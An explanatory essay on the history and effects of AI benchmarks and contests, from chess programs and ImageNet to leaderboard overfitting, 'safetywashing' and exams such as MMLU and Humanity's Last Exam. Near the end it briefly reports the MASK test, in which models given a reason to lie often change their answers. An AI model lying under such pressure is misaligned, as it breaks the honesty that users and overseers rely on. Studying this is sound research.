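In 1950 Claude Shannon, a mathematician at Bell Telephone Laboratories, published the first article on programming a computer to play chess. *Is chess the drosophila of artificial intelligence?* (Ensmenger, 2011) puts a typical master game at 84 turns, with about 38 legal moves at each. That makes 38⁸⁴, or roughly 10¹³³, possible games, far too many for any computer to examine.

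Shannon's practical alternative was to look only a few turns ahead, score each resulting position, and work backwards, a method programmers call minimax. Suppose White has two possible moves, and positive scores favour White. Black's replies to the first move lead to +3 or −5, and replies to the second lead to +1 or 0. Black will always choose the lower score, so the first move is worth −5 to White and the second is worth 0. White therefore plays the second, although the first offered a chance of +3.

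Shannon thought a chess program that examined every move would be slow and weak. He preferred a selective program that followed only the promising lines, as strong players do, but such a program was much harder to specify.

In 1958 the economist and AI pioneer Herbert Simon and his colleague Allen Newell predicted that a computer would be world chess champion within ten years. That forecast failed, and so did a more modest one. In August 1968 John McCarthy, another founder of the field, lost a friendly game to the Scottish champion David Levy at a conference party and remarked that a program would beat Levy within ten years. *The Levy Bet* (Levy and Newborn, 1982) recounts that Levy offered to bet £500 against it, and that McCarthy and their host, Donald Michie, took half each. Levy won the bet in Toronto in 1978 by beating the program CHESS 4.7, according to the Computer History Museum's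 *Levy's Bet*.

In 1980, the computer scientist Edward Fredkin established a three-stage prize for chess programs. The Chess Programming Wiki lists $5,000 for the first program to play at master level, $10,000 for international master level and $100,000 for beating a world champion. The Computer History Museum's *Endgame* describes a 1984 panel of experts that couldn't agree on whether a computer would ever defeat the top human player.

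Thirteen years later, IBM's Deep Blue beat the world champion, Garry Kasparov, in a six-game match that ended on 11 May 1997. It used 480 specially designed chips to examine 200 million positions a second, still following the principle that Shannon had sketched and disliked.

### Did chess lead AI astray?

The "drosophila" in Ensmenger's title is the fruit fly, which geneticists breed because it is cheap, reproduces quickly and is easy to study. AI researchers often called chess their fruit fly. Ensmenger takes the comparison seriously and argues that choosing chess had a drawback.

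Chess had prestige, a written notation, a large stock of recorded games and a rating system. Minimax programs were easy to write, and they got stronger as computers got faster, even without new ideas. Tournaments rewarded strength, so after a minimax program won the American computer championship in the early 1970s, researchers almost completely abandoned selective programs. They also abandoned the original purpose of Newell and Simon, who had wanted to use chess programs to study human thought. People play quite differently from minimax programs, because they rarely look more than a move or two ahead and rely on recognising patterns. McCarthy complained in 1997 that computer chess had developed as if geneticists had spent decades racing their insects and had ended up with mainly "very fast fruit flies".

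Chess also had defenders. The computer scientist Monty Newborn told *Science News* that competition passed good ideas from one generation of programs to the next and eliminated bad ones (Peterson, 1997). Hans Berliner, who had built a leading chess machine, concluded that "brute force is a practical way of doing things" and thought this applied widely. It did apply to checkers (draughts), where the program Chinook used search strategies from chess to become, in effect, world champion. Chess ratings also gave researchers a scale for measuring small improvements, which early language programs lacked.

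Peterson's article also complicates Ensmenger's account of why selective programs disappeared. Early programmers did try to imitate human players, but they couldn't give the programs enough knowledge to avoid serious mistakes. Tournaments may have hastened the end of that approach, but it was losing because it didn't yet work.

Ensmenger is convincing about what happened inside computer chess. His larger claim, that minimax overshadowed other problems across AI, has less support. To support it, he would have to show that people who worked on chess would otherwise have worked on problems such as language or vision, and made progress there. He mentions rule-based expert systems and statistical methods as rival approaches. He also describes how steady progress in chess helped AI's reputation when a hostile British report led to funding cuts in the 1970s, so without chess there might have been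 less AI research.

Go comes closest to testing Ensmenger's argument. When he wrote, the best programs played like advanced amateurs, because Go has too many possible moves for minimax. Some researchers hoped the game would force them to find more general methods.

In March 2016 AlphaGo, built by DeepMind, beat Lee Sedol, one of the world's best Go players, by four games to one. One of its neural networks had learned from expert games to suggest plausible moves, and another estimated who was winning. The program improved both networks by playing against itself, and used them in a tree search to look ahead. The Computer History Museum presents the victory as a sign of the rise of deep learning, the training of neural networks with many layers. AlphaGo was also rather close to the selective program that Shannon had wanted in 1950.

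This supports Ensmenger's argument, since a game that resisted brute force did lead to a more general method. But DeepMind soon applied that method to chess too. In 2017 its program AlphaZero learned chess, Go and the Japanese game shogi from the rules alone and beat the leading conventional chess program, so chess got the "second act" that Ensmenger thought it had missed. It isn't clear that researchers could have done this much earlier by choosing a different game. By 1997 neural networks that learned from self-play were already among the best backgammon players, but Peterson reported that the approach had worked less well for chess and Go. Faster computers and better training methods probably mattered more than which game researchers chose.

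### A desert, a film catalogue and a million photographs

DARPA, the US military's research agency, launched its Grand Challenge in 2003, promising $1 million to the team whose vehicle could drive itself across 142 miles of the Mojave desert in under ten hours. Fifteen vehicles raced on 13 March 2004, and none finished. Carnegie Mellon University's Sandstorm got furthest, covering 7.4 miles before it took a hairpin bend six inches off course and got stuck, according to the university's *No team finishes DARPA's Grand Challenge, but look how far they've come*. socalTECH's *Desert Wins Over Robotic Race Vehicles* (2004) lists distances of 6.7, 1.3 and 0.75 miles among the other results. A high-school team's vehicle hit a wall in the starting area.

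DARPA doubled the prize and held a second race on 8 October 2005, over 132 miles. Five vehicles finished. Stanford's vehicle, Stanley, won in just under seven hours, averaging about 19 miles an hour. Thrun, Montemerlo and colleagues (2006) explain in *Stanley* that they treated the race as a software problem because DARPA had told competitors an ordinary pickup truck could handle the route. Stanley's lasers measured the ground only up to 25 metres ahead, which was not far enough for driving at high speed. The software learned what safe ground looked like from the stretch the lasers had checked, then looked for similar ground farther ahead in the camera image.

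The race tested only part of driving. Two hours before the start, DARPA gave each team a file with nearly 3,000 points along the route, the width of the corridor and the speed limits. Stanley had to find the road and avoid obstacles, but it didn't have to choose a route or deal with moving traffic, which DARPA left to a third race in 2007. DARPA's *Grand Challenge* credits the first two races with creating the research community behind self-driving cars. DARPA is judging its own program, but the progress was impressive. The best vehicle in the first race covered seven miles, and five vehicles finished the second race nineteen months later.

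Netflix was still mainly a DVD rental company when it offered $1 million in October 2006. The goal was to predict how many stars customers would give a film, with an error 10% lower than that of its own system, Cinematch. The contest used the root-mean-square error:

RMSE = √(average of (predicted rating − actual rating)²)

Squaring the errors makes one prediction that is two stars off count as much as four that are each one star off. Cinematch's error was 0.9525, so the target was about 0.857. Simply predicting each film's average rating gave an error of around 1.05, according to *Statistical Significance of the Netflix Challenge* (2012). Cinematch had already cut that error by about 9½%, so Netflix was asking for roughly the same percentage cut again.

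KDnuggets' *Netflix 2007 Progress Prize goes to team KorBell (aka BellKor)* (2007) reports that a team from AT&T achieved an 8.43% improvement within a year. The rest of the improvement took nearly two more years, and rival teams merged to combine their models. Two of these merged teams finished with the same score in 2009. Fortune's *Box office boffo for brainiacs* (2009) reports that the winners had submitted their entry 24 minutes earlier.

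Netflix never used the winning system, which blended hundreds of models. FlowingData's *Why 1m Netflix algorithm never went to production* (2012) quotes the company's engineers, who decided that the extra accuracy "did not seem to justify the engineering effort". By then customers were also streaming films, so Netflix could see what they actually watched, and predicting star ratings had become less important. The company did use two algorithms from the first year, which together reduced the error to 0.88, according to Techdirt's *Why Netflix Never Implemented The Algorithm*. Most of the practical value therefore came in the first year, well before anyone reached the target.

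The ImageNet challenge began in 2010 as a yearly contest on shared data, much like the evaluations DARPA had long run for speech recognition. It set no target. Each system trained on the same 1.2 million photographs, then labelled new ones using 1,000 categories. It could make five guesses per photograph, and its top-5 error was the share of photographs for which all five were wrong.

| Year | Winning top-5 error |
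|---|---|
| 2010 | 28.2% |
| 2011 | 25.8% |
| 2012 | 16.4% |
| 2013 | 11.7% |
| 2014 | 6.7% |
| 2015 | 3.57% |
| 2016 | 2.99% |
| 2017 | 2.25% |

The breakthrough came in 2012, when Alex Krizhevsky, Ilya Sutskever and Geoffrey Hinton of the University of Toronto won with a neural network later known as AlexNet. The runner-up's error rate was about ten percentage points higher. Most earlier entrants had hand-designed the features their programs looked for, such as patterns of edges. AlexNet learned its own features from the photographs, using two graphics cards made for video games. Such networks had existed since the 1980s, but they needed more labelled pictures and computing power than researchers had then. *ImageNet Large Scale Visual Recognition Challenge* (2014) notes that the data had not changed since 2012, so the fall in the error rate from 16.4% to 6.7% over the next two years came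 from better systems.

In 2015 a network called ResNet became the first winner with an error below the human baseline of about 5%. *Introduction to Computer Vision* (2026) mentions that people sometimes called this "super-human" performance. The baseline came mainly from one researcher, Andrej Karpathy, who practised on 500 images and then labelled 1,500. The categories include more than a hundred breeds of dog, so a large part of the task was remembering names. The organisers ended the classification contest in 2017, when there was little room left for improvement.

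### Winning in the wrong way

Shannon and Levesque each picked a task that people seem unable to do without thinking, and assumed that a machine would have to think too. Deep Blue and the language models of 2019 did the tasks, but their success didn't make that assumption any more plausible. Hofstadter, who had once believed that chess required thought, concluded that a machine could bypass it, "the way you can fly without flapping your wings". The Turing test ended in a similar way, when a model that had failed it passed after being given a short set of instructions about slang and shyness.

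Hofstadter objected to the Winograd challenge eight years before anyone beat it, and Newell and Simon wrote in 1958 that a chess program should find good moves for the right reasons. These cases don't fit well with the common accusation that AI's critics redefine intelligence after each success.

The other contests caused much less of this disappointment. DARPA wanted vehicles that could cross a desert and didn't care whether they drove as a human would. ImageNet's organisers wanted better image recognition and got it, by a method that made good use of their large dataset. Netflix got the accuracy it asked for, but in a form it couldn't use. People complain about the winning method mainly when a task stands in for a broader ability that nobody knows how to measure directly.

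RoboCup's organisers have tried to deal with this problem in advance. They started the competition in 1997, the year of Deep Blue's victory, because they thought AI needed a challenge that involved a physical body. RoboCup's *Objective* sets the goal of a team of humanoid robots beating the most recent World Cup winners under official rules by the middle of the century. The organisers justified the fifty-year timescale partly by comparing it with the time from the Wright brothers' first aircraft to the Moon landing, although that took sixty-six years. Every year they revise the rules to bring the game closer to the real world and to discourage tricks that work only in the competition.

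Rossi, Paetzel-Prüsmann and colleagues (2024), in *The human in the loop*, point out that football's rules place no limits on a player's shape. A robot as large as the goal would make an unbeatable goalkeeper, and one with a built-in cannon could score from anywhere, but nobody would be impressed. Rossi and colleagues discuss limits on speed, strength and precision, and a rule that robots may communicate only through sounds or signals that people could perceive. Such rules come much closer than the rules of chess did to defining the ability the organisers care about, though they may look unfair to the machines.

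Until recently, humanoid robots were far from having unfair physical advantages over people. In 2024 Rossi and colleagues reported that human-sized robots were so unsteady that each needed a person walking behind to catch it. The fastest running humanoid they knew of reached 9 kilometres an hour, about a fifth of Usain Bolt's top speed. The headline of Asia Business Daily's *China Hosts First Humanoid Robot Soccer Tournament* compared the robot players at a 2025 event in Beijing to children of five or six.

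On 5 July 2026, two German university teams played the first eleven-a-side match between humanoid robots, in Incheon, South Korea. B-Human, from Bremen, beat a team from Leipzig 4–0 in a match that lasted one half. Both teams had competed in the middle of the competition's three size classes. RoboCup's *While the World Watches Soccer, Robots Made History in Incheon* (2026) calls the match a major milestone toward its 2050 goal. According to DFKI's *Germany's Human Soccer Team Is Out, Bremen's Robots Are World Champions* (2026), the robots had learned to move by trial and error, through deep reinforcement learning.

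## How is a hard test supposed to move research, and does it?

Most milestone benchmarks offer no prize money, so their makers must expect them to change research in some other way. Defenders of benchmarks make several claims about how this works, and evidence for one often doesn't support the others.

A hard test is supposed to get researchers who would otherwise choose their own problems and data to work on the same task, where they can compare methods and copy the ones that do well. Koch, Denton and colleagues (2021) point out in *Reduced, Reused and Recycled* that this also helps poorer groups, because a well-funded institution pays to collect and label the data and everyone else can use it. Another claim is that neutral scoring can settle disputes between rival approaches. A ranking is also supposed to give credit quickly, since reviewers and employers can see that a stranger's method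 worked before they understand why.

A test that shows how far machines are behind humans may also lead funders to pay for work to close the gap, and governments can use it to track how fast the gap closes. *Safetywashing* (Ren, Basart et al., 2024) describes a benchmark as an implicit competition between developers that also provides information to guide policy.

### Speech recognition gets a referee

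The common task method organises research around a shared dataset, a fixed metric and a neutral scorer. It took shape in American speech recognition, a field with a bad reputation. In 1969 John Pierce, an executive at Bell Labs, compared the field's appeal to funders with that of "schemes for turning water into gasoline". Apart from one programme in the early 1970s, the field received little government money until the mid-1980s.

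Koch and Peterson (2024), in *From Protoscience to Epistemic Monoculture*, describe how Allen Sears, a DARPA programme manager with a small budget, proposed a new way to award grants in 1985. Teams would transcribe recordings they had never heard, and the team with the most correct words would get the grant. Everyone had to share their methods. DARPA chose the problem and the measure of success. Academics were used to choosing these themselves, and one speech researcher complained that the arrangement was "like being in first grade again".

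The first tests were planned for March 1987. Pallett's *Test Procedures for the March 1987 DARPA Benchmark Tests* set rules for both recorded speech and "live talkers". David Pallett worked at the National Bureau of Standards, a government measurement laboratory with no system in the contest. Carnegie Mellon University entered a system that followed hand-written rules. The company BBN entered a hidden Markov model, which learns from recordings how each speech sound tends to be pronounced and how likely it is to follow another. BBN's model won narrowly. A year later, with five more teams invited, it beat the rule-based system decisively.

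Linguists had dismissed such models as "dumb engineering", and Koch and Peterson argue that the tests settled a question that years of debate had not. That seems right, although a narrow win between two systems would not have settled it without the second contest. The metric was crude because it gave trivial and important words equal weight. Both sides could still accept it, since it didn't depend on anyone's theory of language.

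DARPA's common tasks began as a protection against fraud, according to a 2011 talk abstract from the American Association for the Advancement of Science (AAAS). They turned out to be very good at spreading technical knowledge, and the abstract suggests that their most important effects may have been lower barriers to entry and faster communication.

The statistician David Donoho made the method famous outside the field. His *50 Years of Data Science* (2017) lists its components as a public training dataset, a group of competitors, and a referee who scores their entries on data they can't see. Donoho took the name "Common Task Framework" from the linguist Mark Liberman and considered the method the crucial, underappreciated reason for the success of predictive modelling.

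By then most machine learning researchers had stopped relying on an independent evaluator to score their models. Hardt and Recht (2021), in *Patterns, predictions, and actions*, trace the change to the late 1980s, when a graduate student, David Aha, put a collection of datasets online for anyone to download. Researchers could then score their own models as often as they liked.

### What repeated testing should do to a score

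Statisticians usually advise against using a test set until the end of a project. A model's score on the test examples can differ from its true accuracy because of sampling error, and if many people test many models on the same examples, some will score well by luck.

The damage is small if researchers choose all their models before seeing any scores. Blum and Hardt (2015), in *The Ladder*, start from a standard result. For k models, the probability that at least one score is off by more than ε is at most

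2k · exp(−2ε²n).

Setting this to 5% and solving for ε gives √(ln(40k) / 2n). With 10,000 test examples, one model's score is then within 1.4 percentage points of the truth. For a thousand models the margin is 2.3 points, and for a million it is only 3.0, because k appears inside a logarithm.

This guarantee fails once researchers use earlier scores to choose the next model. Blum and Hardt demonstrate the failure with an attack that requires no skill. Suppose a test has 10,000 yes-or-no questions. A competitor submits 1,000 sets of random answers, keeps the roughly 500 that score above 50%, and answers each question by majority vote among them. Each of these sets agrees with the answer key slightly more often than chance, and the vote combines these small advantages. The combined entry will score about 57%, although its accuracy on new questions is exactly 50%. With 10,000 random submissions,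 it would score about 71%. The error now grows with √(k/n), far faster than under the guarantee, where it depended on the logarithm.

Serious researchers don't build models this way, but they do something similar when they keep every change that raises the score and discard every change that lowers it. Over the years, thousands of researchers did this with the same few test sets.

Blum and Hardt's remedy, the Ladder, gives competitors less information. The leaderboard stores the best score so far and updates it only if a new model beats it by a set margin. Otherwise it repeats the old score, so the competitor doesn't learn whether the new model was slightly better or much worse. If the margin is one percentage point, the score can improve at most about a hundred times, however many models people submit. In the attack above, the competitor could no longer tell which random answers to keep.

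The Ladder's worst-case error is proportional to (log(kn)/n)^⅓ for k submissions and n test examples. This guarantee is loose, since the formula without its constant gives 12 points for 1,000 submissions on 10,000 examples, more than the attack achieved. But the bound grows slowly, and 100,000 submissions raise it only to 13 points. The guarantee also assumes one account per competitor. *Toward a Better Understanding of Leaderboard* (2015) proves a guarantee in which the number of test examples needed grows in proportion to the number of accounts.

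Blum and Hardt also compared the two kinds of leaderboard on 1,785 real submissions to a photo-rating contest on Kaggle, a website that hosts such competitions. The Ladder produced almost the same ranking as Kaggle's ordinary leaderboard, which showed little sign of the danger described in their theory, overfitting, in which models are tuned to the quirks of particular test examples.

### ImageNet, rebuilt

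By 2018 researchers had been tuning models on ImageNet's public images for years. To measure the effect, Recht, Roelofs and colleagues (2019) built a new test set in *Do ImageNet Classifiers Generalize to ImageNet?*. They again took images from the photo site Flickr, from about the same period as the originals, and had online workers select them under the original instructions. They then ran existing models on 10,000 new images.

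| Model | Accuracy, original images | Accuracy, new images | Original rank | New rank |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| PNASNet | 82.9% | 72.2% | 1 | 3 |
| NASNet | 82.5% | 72.2% | 4 | 1 |
| ResNet-152 | 78.3% | 67.0% | 21 | 21 |
| VGG-19 | 74.2% | 61.9% | 43 | 44 |
| AlexNet | 56.5% | 44.0% | 64 | 64 |

Every model did worse, though their ranking hardly changed. Accuracy typically fell by 11 to 14 points when only a model's first guess counted, much too large a drop to be chance. When the best model had five guesses, as in the ImageNet contest, it fell from 96% to 90%, a loss equal to about five years of progress.

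Overfitting would have produced a different pattern. The newest models came after the most years of tuning, so they should have lost the most, but they lost slightly less than the older ones. Recht and colleagues summarise the relationship as

new accuracy = 1.11 × original accuracy − 20.2,

so a gain of 10 points on the old images went with a gain of about 11 on the new ones. They found the same pattern on CIFAR-10, a smaller collection of tiny pictures that researchers had probably tuned to even more heavily. They think the new images were simply a little harder. When they built a test from only the easiest candidates, the original scores came back almost exactly.

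This is reassuring for anyone who used ImageNet to choose between methods, but it weakens claims that a model has passed a human baseline. Those claims depend on the score itself, which moved by more than ten points after a slight change in how workers selected photographs.

In *The emerging science of machine learning benchmarks*, Moritz Hardt of the Max Planck Institute for Intelligent Systems writes that benchmarks "shouldn't have worked and, yet, they did", and concludes that rankings are their main contribution to science. Researchers built a dataset called ImageNot from noisy web data, deliberately matching ImageNet only in size. When they trained the main models of the ImageNet years on it from scratch, the models ranked in the same order as on ImageNet.

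There are at least two plausible reasons for this. Blum and Hardt suggest that researchers who only check whether a new model clearly beats the previous best are in effect running the Ladder. The Kaggle data also showed that the leading entries tended to fail on the same examples. If competing models share most of their mistakes, an unlucky choice of test images lowers all their scores together without changing their ranking.

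Hardt doubts that language models will show the same stability. Everyone who competed on ImageNet could train on the same pictures, whereas companies train language models on different huge collections of web text, which may contain material close to the test. A worse model may score higher because its training prepared it better for the test. Hardt proposes giving every model the same extra training on the task before testing it, which works only if the evaluator has enough suitable examples and the developer allows it.

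### Which benchmark decides the winner?

Many tests of language models combine scores from several tasks, so the winner can depend on which tasks the makers include. In *The Benchmark Lottery*, Dehghani, Tay and colleagues (2021) ranked about 55 models using different selections of the eight tasks in SuperGLUE. Six different models came first in at least one of the 70 possible selections of four tasks, and almost 60 of those selections gave a different top three. Many of the models were variations on one design, so some of these changes are probably noise between close scores. Even so, a researcher who reported only the winner would partly be reporting the makers' choice of tasks.

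Adding models to a leaderboard can also change the winner. Suppose a leaderboard orders models by their average rank across three tasks, and model A beats model B on two of them. A leads with an average of 1.33 to B's 1.67. Two weaker models then enter. They lose to both A and B on the first two tasks, but on the third they finish between B and A. A's average rank worsens to 2 while B's stays at 1.67, so B takes the lead even though neither model has changed. Hardt compares such leaderboards to voting systems, which also have no perfect way of combining preferences.

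Dehghani and colleagues worry more about what happens once researchers see a method as the best. More of them work on it and find better settings for it, so it improves further. A method that suits a less popular benchmark never gets this attention. In fields without standard tests, such as recommender systems, researchers can instead be tempted to pick datasets that make their method look good.

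### Do researchers really gather around a few tests?

Data from Papers With Code, a website that catalogued which datasets machine learning papers used, suggest that researchers do concentrate on a few datasets. Koch and colleagues analysed 26,691 papers from 2015 to 2020 on 133 kinds of task, such as recognising faces or translating text. They measured concentration with the Gini coefficient, which economists use to measure income inequality. It is 0 if researchers use every dataset equally often and close to 1 if they use one dataset almost exclusively. If one dataset had 70 uses and three others had 10 each, the coefficient would be 0.60 after correcting for the small number of datasets.

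That was also the median across tasks in 2020. After allowing for the size and age of each research community, the coefficient had risen by 0.113 in five years. The trend was weaker in language research. Datasets from twelve institutions accounted for over half of all dataset use across the website.

Researchers also borrowed tests made for other purposes. In half of the computer vision communities, at least 72% of dataset use involved data from another task. Only 7.5% of papers on generating images used a dataset built for that task. Researchers were making many new datasets, but their colleagues mostly used familiar ones.

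Newer evidence suggests these habits have lasted. *AgentExpt* (2025), which catalogued 108,825 AI papers, found that in recent years more than 70% of the methods researchers chose for comparison had already been used in earlier papers. *Data Processing for Offline Evaluation in Recommender Systems* (2026) reports that a few popular datasets dominate recommender systems research, while many others are rarely used.

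The claim that a shared target concentrates effort is well supported, but these figures don't show that the concentration is good for research. Koch and colleagues say that some of it is healthy, because a test's scores don't mean much until many researchers use it, and that good datasets are expensive to make. They suspect that the concentration lets the twelve institutions set the agenda for everyone else, but leave that question to other work.

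Koch and Peterson estimate that publications on deep learning rose sharply from 2013, while work on rival methods stayed flat and so shrank as a share of a growing field. They call the result a "monoculture" and partly blame benchmarking. If a top conference expects a record score, the safest plan is to improve the current best method slightly. Machine learning papers once commonly included a learning curve, which plots accuracy against the number of training examples and so shows which methods need little data. Tables of accuracy have largely replaced it. *The Social Structure of Scientific Evaluation*, a later version of their argument, adds that deep learning models are hard to interpret, which left researchers with few ways to judge them except more benchmarks.

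*Position* (2026) also criticizes the focus on benchmark numbers, calling it "epistemically fragile", and argues that the field should value papers for their ideas instead.

Neural networks were unfashionable in the 2000s and few researchers worked on them until a benchmark brought them back, which weakens the monoculture argument. A community that judged work by theoretical elegance would probably have kept ignoring them. Even without leaderboards, researchers might have abandoned the rival methods after 2012 because deep learning worked better. Koch and Peterson make a good case that benchmarking speeds up whichever approach is winning, but it is less clear that it has kept researchers from finding a better one.

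### Would more computing power have been enough?

A more basic objection is that benchmarks get credit for gains that faster computers would have brought anyway. Koch and Peterson supply much of the evidence themselves. AlexNet, which won the 2012 ImageNet contest, had nearly the same design as a network from 1989. The main difference was its size, which graphics processors made possible. It had 60 million adjustable parameters instead of about 10,000. Koch and Peterson also see almost no major innovation in neural network design between 2017 and 2021, when progress came mostly from larger models and more data.

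Ren and colleagues found that training compute, the amount of calculation used to train a model, predicts general ability well, with a rank correlation of 96.5% among models that had not yet had chat training. A company can also track progress without an exam, because a language model's error at predicting the next word falls predictably as models and datasets grow.

But the correlation comes from models built after nearly everyone had agreed to scale up neural networks, so it can't explain how they came to agree. According to Koch and Peterson, researchers showed in 2007 that graphics processors could greatly speed up neural network training. The field didn't change direction until after AlexNet's victory five years later. In *Perspectives on the State and Future of Deep Learning* (2023), the machine learning researcher Andrew Gordon Wilson recalls a stigma around deep learning and says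 it took striking results on a familiar benchmark to start changing minds. Wilson thinks acceptance might have taken many more years without such tests.

Insiders' memories are weak evidence, especially when they come from people whose approach won. *Persistence Paradox in Dynamic Science* (2025) cites a well-known review that names AlexNet as the catalyst of the deep learning revolution, but Geoffrey Hinton, one of the review's three authors, helped build AlexNet. Neural networks were also doing well on other image and language tasks at the time, so another result might have persuaded people a little later. Most likely, ImageNet brought the change forward by some years, and computing power and data then determined how far it went.

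ImageNet also supplied the training data that the winning method needed, which most of today's milestone benchmarks don't do. Humanity's Last Exam is only a test, so its influence has to come from how people respond to the scores.

Hardt notes that chief executives quote their models' MMLU scores to shareholders, and that a small competitor's success on reasoning benchmarks once shook stock markets. This is decent evidence that scores influence investors. There is much less evidence that they have changed policy. Ren and colleagues say that benchmarks can guide policy, but they don't test the claim.

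### When the warning is also a target

Several makers of hard tests, including the Center for AI Safety, work to reduce the risks of advanced AI and see their benchmarks partly as warnings. This has caused a dispute, because if hard tests do concentrate effort and attract money, a test of dangerous or very general abilities could help bring those abilities about.

The usual defence against the concern that hard tests speed up AI development is that companies already have strong commercial reasons to improve their models, so a public exam adds little pressure and lets everyone else see what is coming. This is plausible for broad academic knowledge, which companies were already measuring, but it conflicts with the claim that milestone benchmarks guide research for years. A benchmark's maker can't claim that it will steer the field without speeding it up, unless it steers researchers towards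 something other than raw ability. The risk of speeding up development is probably greatest for a test that identifies a neglected weakness and provides the data to fix it, which is also the kind of test most likely to be useful to researchers.

One response is to set milestones for safety instead, so that the competition rewards safer systems. Ren and colleagues, several of whom later worked on Humanity's Last Exam, checked whether existing safety benchmarks could play this role. They collected the scores of 26 chat models on twelve tests of ability, such as MMLU, and used principal component analysis to find the weighted combination of scores on which the models differed most. This combination accounted for about 71% of the variation between models, so they used it as a general capability score. They then calculated how closely each safety benchmark's ranking of the models matched the ranking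 by capability.

| Safety benchmark | What it is supposed to measure | Correlation with capability |
|---|---|---|
| ETHICS | Recognising everyday moral considerations | 82.2% |
| TruthfulQA | Avoiding common misconceptions | 81.2% |
| MT-Bench | Giving answers that people prefer | 78.7% |
| GPQA | Supervising systems that know more than people | 77.7% |
| Discrim-Eval | Treating groups equally in decisions | 33.2% |
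| Human Jailbreaks | Resisting prompts meant to defeat safeguards | −31.4% |
| Sycophancy | Not just repeating the user's view | −66.8% |
| WMDP, biosecurity | Lacking knowledge useful for weapons | −87.5% |

Higher scores mean safer behaviour on every test here, so a negative figure means more capable models did worse. For comparison, the ordinary ability tests had an average correlation of 67.5% with one another. By that standard, around half of the safety benchmarks mostly measured general ability. A company could train a larger model, see its TruthfulQA score rise and announce progress on safety, which Ren and colleagues call "safetywashing".

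A benchmark's choice of metric can matter as much as its topic. A well-calibrated model is right on 70% of the answers it gives with 70% confidence. The models' Brier scores, which mix calibration with accuracy, had a 95.5% correlation with accuracy. With a metric that isolates calibration error, the correlation was 20.1%.

A safety benchmark can be useful even if its scores correlate highly with capability. If larger models repeat fewer falsehoods, that is a real benefit, and Ren and colleagues conclude only that safety researchers should work on problems that scaling won't solve. Their sample ranged from a model with half a billion parameters to some of the largest open models of early 2024. Almost any test will rank such different models similarly, so the correlations might be lower among leading models of similar ability. This wide range explains the negative correlations less easily,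 as they show that some problems grew worse with capability.

Ren and colleagues recommend that every new safety benchmark report its correlation with capability, and that benchmark makers aim for a low one. They don't expect guidance on proper use to be enough. BBQ, a test of social bias, includes questions with clear answers only for comparison with its ambiguous ones. Google DeepMind still reported results on the clear questions as a safety metric, although their correlation with capability was 76.8%.

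In 2025 Ren and several of the same colleagues released their own test, MASK, which separates honesty from knowledge. They first ask a model a neutral question to find out what it believes, then give it a reason to lie and check whether its answer changes. Larger models had more accurate beliefs but were no more honest about them.

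## What happened to the hard exams of knowledge?

MMLU, one of the tests that Ren and colleagues used to measure general ability, belongs to a series of exams that began with GLUE in 2018. Researchers built most of them because models had done too well on the earlier ones.

| Benchmark | Released | Questions | Human baseline | Launch score | Overtaken |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GLUE | April 2018 | Nine language tasks | 87.1 (crowd workers) | About 70 | June 2019 |
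| SuperGLUE | May 2019 | Eight harder language tasks | 89.8 (mostly crowd workers) | 71.5 | January 2021 |
| MMLU | September 2020 | Multiple choice in 57 subjects | 34.5% (crowd workers), 89.8% (estimate for experts) | 48.9% | At release (crowd workers), December 2023 (experts) |
| BIG-bench | June 2022 | 204 varied tasks | Average of human raters | Below 20 out of 100 | April 2022, on 58 tasks |
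| BIG-Bench Hard | October 2022 | 23 of the BIG-bench tasks | 67.7% (average rater) | 73.9% | At release |
| GPQA | November 2023 | 448 multiple-choice science questions | 65% (experts) | 39% | September 2024 |
| Humanity's Last Exam | January 2025 | 2,500, mostly short-answer | None measured | 8.5% | No baseline to pass |

### From grammar to graduate school

GLUE was designed to reward systems that could handle many kinds of language task, because most systems at the time handled only one. It mostly reused existing datasets, such as film reviews to label as positive or negative. GLUE had no overall human baseline until 2019, when two researchers briefly trained crowd workers on the tasks and measured their score at 87.1. A Microsoft system passed that score within months.

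SuperGLUE took its tasks from proposals by outside researchers, keeping those that most college-educated English speakers could do but BERT, then a leading language model, could not. One task used Winograd sentences. At launch, the best system scored 18 points below the human baseline. Systems from Microsoft and Google closed the gap in about twenty months.

Dan Hendrycks and his colleagues built MMLU to measure how much models had learned from their training text, using practice questions in subjects from elementary mathematics to professional law. Crowd workers scored 34.5%, which the largest version of GPT-3 had already beaten. The researchers estimated that experts would score 89.8%, using the scores of test-takers at the 95th percentile where an exam published them and an educated guess where it didn't.

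In December 2023 Google announced that Gemini Ultra was the first model to beat this expert figure, with 90.0%. The model produced 32 answers to each question, and the software used the most common one if enough of them agreed. Under the usual procedure Gemini Ultra scored 83.7%, below GPT-4's score in March. Aryo Gema and colleagues later estimated that about 6.5% of MMLU's questions contain errors, so a score of 90% was already close to the ceiling.

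About 450 researchers contributed tasks to BIG-bench, such as guessing a film from emoji and finding checkmate in one move. The models tested in the BIG-bench paper scored below 20 on a scale where 100 meant very good performance. But the tasks had been public since 2021, and two months before the paper appeared, Google reported that its model PaLM had scored higher than the average human rater on 58 of them combined.

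Another group then picked out 23 tasks on which no model had beaten the average rater and called them BIG-Bench Hard. Earlier tests had asked models for an immediate answer. The paper that introduced the benchmark also reported that OpenAI's Codex improved from an average of 56.6% to 73.9% when asked to write out its reasoning first, passing the raters' average of 67.7%. In February 2025, Google DeepMind replaced all 23 tasks with harder ones to create BIG-Bench Extra Hard, on which the best score at launch was 44.8%.

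GPQA was instead designed for studying how people could supervise AI systems that know more than they do, so it needed questions that a capable outsider couldn't answer even with a search engine. Specialists wrote questions in biology, physics and chemistry, and people with doctorates in other fields spent over half an hour trying to answer each one. In September 2024 OpenAI had experts take GPQA Diamond, the benchmark's hardest subset. They averaged 69.7%, and the company's new reasoning model, o1, scored about 77%.

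### Seventy thousand attempts to stump a model

Days after o1's release, the Center for AI Safety and Scale AI asked the public for even harder questions. They offered $5,000 for each of the best 50 questions and $500 for each of the next 500. Anyone with an accepted question could also become a co-author of the paper. Nearly 1,000 people from 50 countries contributed.

Humanity's Last Exam used adversarial filtering, which means keeping only the questions that current AI systems get wrong. *A benchmark of expert-level academic questions to assess AI capabilities* describes how contributors had to test each question on GPT-4o, Gemini 1.5 Pro, Claude 3.5 Sonnet and o1 before submitting it. Questions without images were also tested on o1-mini and o1-preview. A short-answer question qualified only if every model failed. A multiple-choice question could still qualify if one model answered correctly,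 since that model might have guessed. If a model reached the right answer through faulty reasoning, the organisers encouraged the contributor to change the question, for example by adding answer choices.

Contributors made more than 70,000 attempts, and about 13,000 questions passed. In the first round of review, one to three people with graduate degrees in the subject scored each question and suggested improvements. About 6,000 candidates remained after this round. In the second round, organisers and expert reviewers approved the final selection.

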